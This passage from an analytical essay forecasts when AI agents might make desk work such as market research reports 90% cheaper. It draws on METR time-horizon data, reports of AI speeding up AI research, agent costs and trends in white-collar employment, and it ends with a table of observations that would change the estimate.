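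AI forecasters have also underestimated the speed of progress. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* discusses a forecast its author made early in 2026, that by December the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The record was then about five hours, but a new model reached about 12 within a month or so, and the author concluded that the forecast had been too low. In November the best public models reached 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, so the original forecast was quite good. If progress on desk work were twice as fast as the vendor expects, the 90% saving would arrive in mid-2028.

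The dates therefore run from mid-2028 to 2039, with the middle around the end of 2030.

### Why agents may not belong with the older tools

PageMaker automated typesetting but not writing, and digital cameras did not reduce the cost of actors. An agent can search for sources, analyse the figures, draw the charts and write the text, so the cost-share limit that explains Lucas's error hardly applies to desk work. The share of the work an agent can do also has no obvious ceiling, and it will rise again if next year's agent can interview respondents and present the results.

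Agents also improve much faster than the older tools did and, unlike film cameras, they are helping to build their successors. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers work (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*).

The most serious difference concerns jobs. Earlier technologies destroyed occupations, but people moved into new ones, such as compositing digital effects. If agents make the extra reports, check them and run any services that grow up around them, higher demand creates work for agents instead of people. A tool that removes 99% of the labour in a report keeps everyone employed only if output grows a hundredfold, and with that much automation the elasticity of demand makes little difference to employment.

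Computers came to be used for most of the work in animation, and machine translation can do every step of a translation, yet leading films did not get cheaper and translators did not disappear. Katzenberg's forecast about AI in animation also missed its deadline. A tool that did nearly every step and also the checking, well enough that nobody wanted a person involved, would be new. Whether agents are close to that is an empirical question.

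### How long a task can agents finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress with a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its staff first estimate how long a human expert takes over each task. They then fit a curve that relates this time to an agent's chance of success. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (human time ÷ horizon)^*b*)

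A task as long as the horizon has a 50% chance of success, and *b* determines how quickly the chance falls for longer tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours. If a desk report takes an analyst 100 hours, horizons would reach that length in about seven months at this rate. Over the vendor's three years, they would double ten times, reaching tasks that take a person more than 13 years of work.

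*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that errors in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Because the horizons grow so fast, an error of that size changes the date of a milestone by only about four months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician William Fithian (2026), found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the early growth was less impressive than it looked.

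The larger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble office work. A computer can check the answers to most of them, and agents do worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor's group had agents write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. Much of a market research report is checkable, such as the arithmetic and the sources, but whether it addresses the right question is a matter of judgement.

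*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart would have agents succeeding 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the task length at OpenAI and 177 times the length at Google, which implies that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

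Those ratios are probably too large. Naam's 26.7 hours appears to be for 80% success, but METR measured almost the same length for 50%. In the formula above, with *b* set to 1, an 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one, or just under 7 hours. That is still about 34 times OpenAI's figure. Some of the remaining gap may come from requests that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, a firm that wants to stop employing people for desk work needs agents that reliably complete messy requests, and agents are much weaker at this than the headline horizon suggests.

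### Are agents speeding up their own development?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main reason the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the assessment's central finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the speedup. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

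In the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model, a speed-up of this size had a less than 4% chance. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and the forecasters mostly assume the model was wrong. Their dates also move a lot. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the middle estimate for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), barely changed the dates, but in November the group moved its forecast for automated researchers to 2027. Several of the methods behind the November date extrapolate from recent data on Anthropic, so their agreement supports the date less than it seems to.

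In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that the METR report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because the research also needs computing power for experiments. Readers tended to treat these two conclusions as one. A doubling of speed has already disproved the strictest versions of the computing-power objection, but a shortage of computing power could still appear later. This objection applies the cost-share argument to time instead of money.

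By contrast, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

That percentage counts a change that an engineer glanced at the same as one that took all afternoon, so it does not mean that AI saves only 12% of the labour. If steering takes half as long as writing the code used to, the saving is 56%. The saving reaches 90% only if steering takes no more than about 11% of the old time. Forecasting costs requires knowing how long steering takes, which Google hasn't published.

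OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar division of work. It states that agents can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The equivalent in market research would be an agency that keeps its senior staff and hires few juniors.

### What an agent's work costs

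The price of a single run can be as misleading as the one-dollar price given for a presentation slide in 1987. In 2026 Google said its agents had built an operating system for $916. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues questioned the claim in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026) and called for independent evaluation. Anyone quoting such a price should check whether it includes earlier failed runs and pay for the people who wrote the instructions and tested the result.

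Bills from regular use are more informative, and some are very high. Udinmwen reports that individual AI researchers at OpenAI run up as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. If such a researcher costs the company $5,000 a day, the agents have to do the work of nearly five more researchers to pay for themselves. But $23,000 is the maximum, and the typical bill is presumably much lower. OpenAI also has strong reasons to spend heavily, because getting a better model sooner is worth a great deal to it.

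The spending looks like quality escalation. OpenAI's researchers are writing more code and running more experiments, and those figures show no sign that the company is spending less on research. A market research firm has thinner margins, so it would watch its spending more closely. It would also need less computing, since a report requires far fewer calculations than an experiment on an AI model.

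Agents' success rates vary sharply between tasks that look similar from outside. OpenAI's agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs its models. A firm that used a trial on the first kind of work to budget for the second would badly underestimate its costs. The success rate in the cost formula therefore has to come from a trial on the firm's own work.

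### White-collar jobs so far

The best recent figures on employment come from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports the two groups' finding that the United States has 1.5 million, or about 4.5%, fewer white-collar jobs than its trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs.

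The researchers say the missing workers were never hired, which matches a simulation of AI workers in which losses appeared first in hiring. But they also name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. The decline began in 2023, well before agents could do much office work, so agents can't have started it. The estimate of missing jobs also depends on the assumed growth trend. If white-collar jobs would have grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, the estimate falls by nearly half.

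Entry-level hiring gives a more direct test of Amodei's warning. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3–8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the wider economy. That difference is consistent with AI reducing junior hiring, but it is far from the loss of half the jobs that Amodei warned of. The earliest date in his range, May 2026, has passed, but the range extends to 2030.

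Some groups are doing much worse than the average. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that recent graduates in computer science and related fields face a job market as tough as in a major recession. *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization.'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the consultancy PwC found employers now ask for more in entry-level posts, so young applicants can't get them. A statistician would count these posts as surviving, but graduates who can't get them would say that Amodei was right.

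### The adjusted forecast

Based only on the record of old predictions, the vendor has a 20% chance of being right about desk work by the end of 2029. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast should put the chance higher. The middle of that forecast's range is a 50% chance that AI able to do all office work exists by the end of 2027. If desk work has an 80% chance of becoming 90% cheaper by the end of 2029 when such AI arrives by then, and a 20% chance when it doesn't, the combined chance is 50%.

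Both views deserve weight. The time horizons are strong evidence that agents improve faster than anything in the reference class, but the short horizons on real work and the amount of human steering suggest that checking will stay expensive for some time. An estimate midway between the two views is about 35%. This is a judgement, and a reader who trusts METR's assessment of Anthropic more could reasonably say 45%.

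A 90% fall in the cost of the whole product is less likely. For a desk report, it would require the cost of desk work to fall by almost 95%, which has perhaps a 20% chance of happening by the same date. For a survey report, the chance is under 5%, and nearly all of that depends on the use of simulated respondents. The middle estimates are still that the cost falls by 76% for the desk report and 40% for the survey report, and that in both cases more reports are produced and fewer people do the desk work. The job estimates are the least certain because they depend on an elasticity that nobody has measured.

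Several things that anyone can check over the next two years should change these numbers:

| Observation | Raises the chance of a 90% cut | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Success on real tasks of several hours | Above 90% without help | Still near half at the end of 2027 |
| Human steering | Laboratories report that it takes under a tenth of the old time | Time per job stops falling |
| Full cost, with checks and failures | Research firms publish audited savings of 80% or more | Savings stay below half |
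| Prices that clients pay | Fall for a report of the same scope | Stay level while reports get longer |
| Simulated respondents | Predict real sales about as well as surveys do | Clients try them and go back to people |
| AI that outperforms the best researchers | Arrives in 2027 | Has not arrived by the end of 2028 |

Two further observations concern jobs more than cost. If interest rates fall and junior hiring recovers, AI was probably a minor cause of the missing jobs. If hiring stays weak in the industries that use AI most but recovers elsewhere, Amodei's forecast deserves more weight, even if its timing proves too early. If research firms sell many more reports without hiring anyone to produce them, agents are doing the new work as well as the old, which is the strongest reason to stop using typesetters and translators as a guide.
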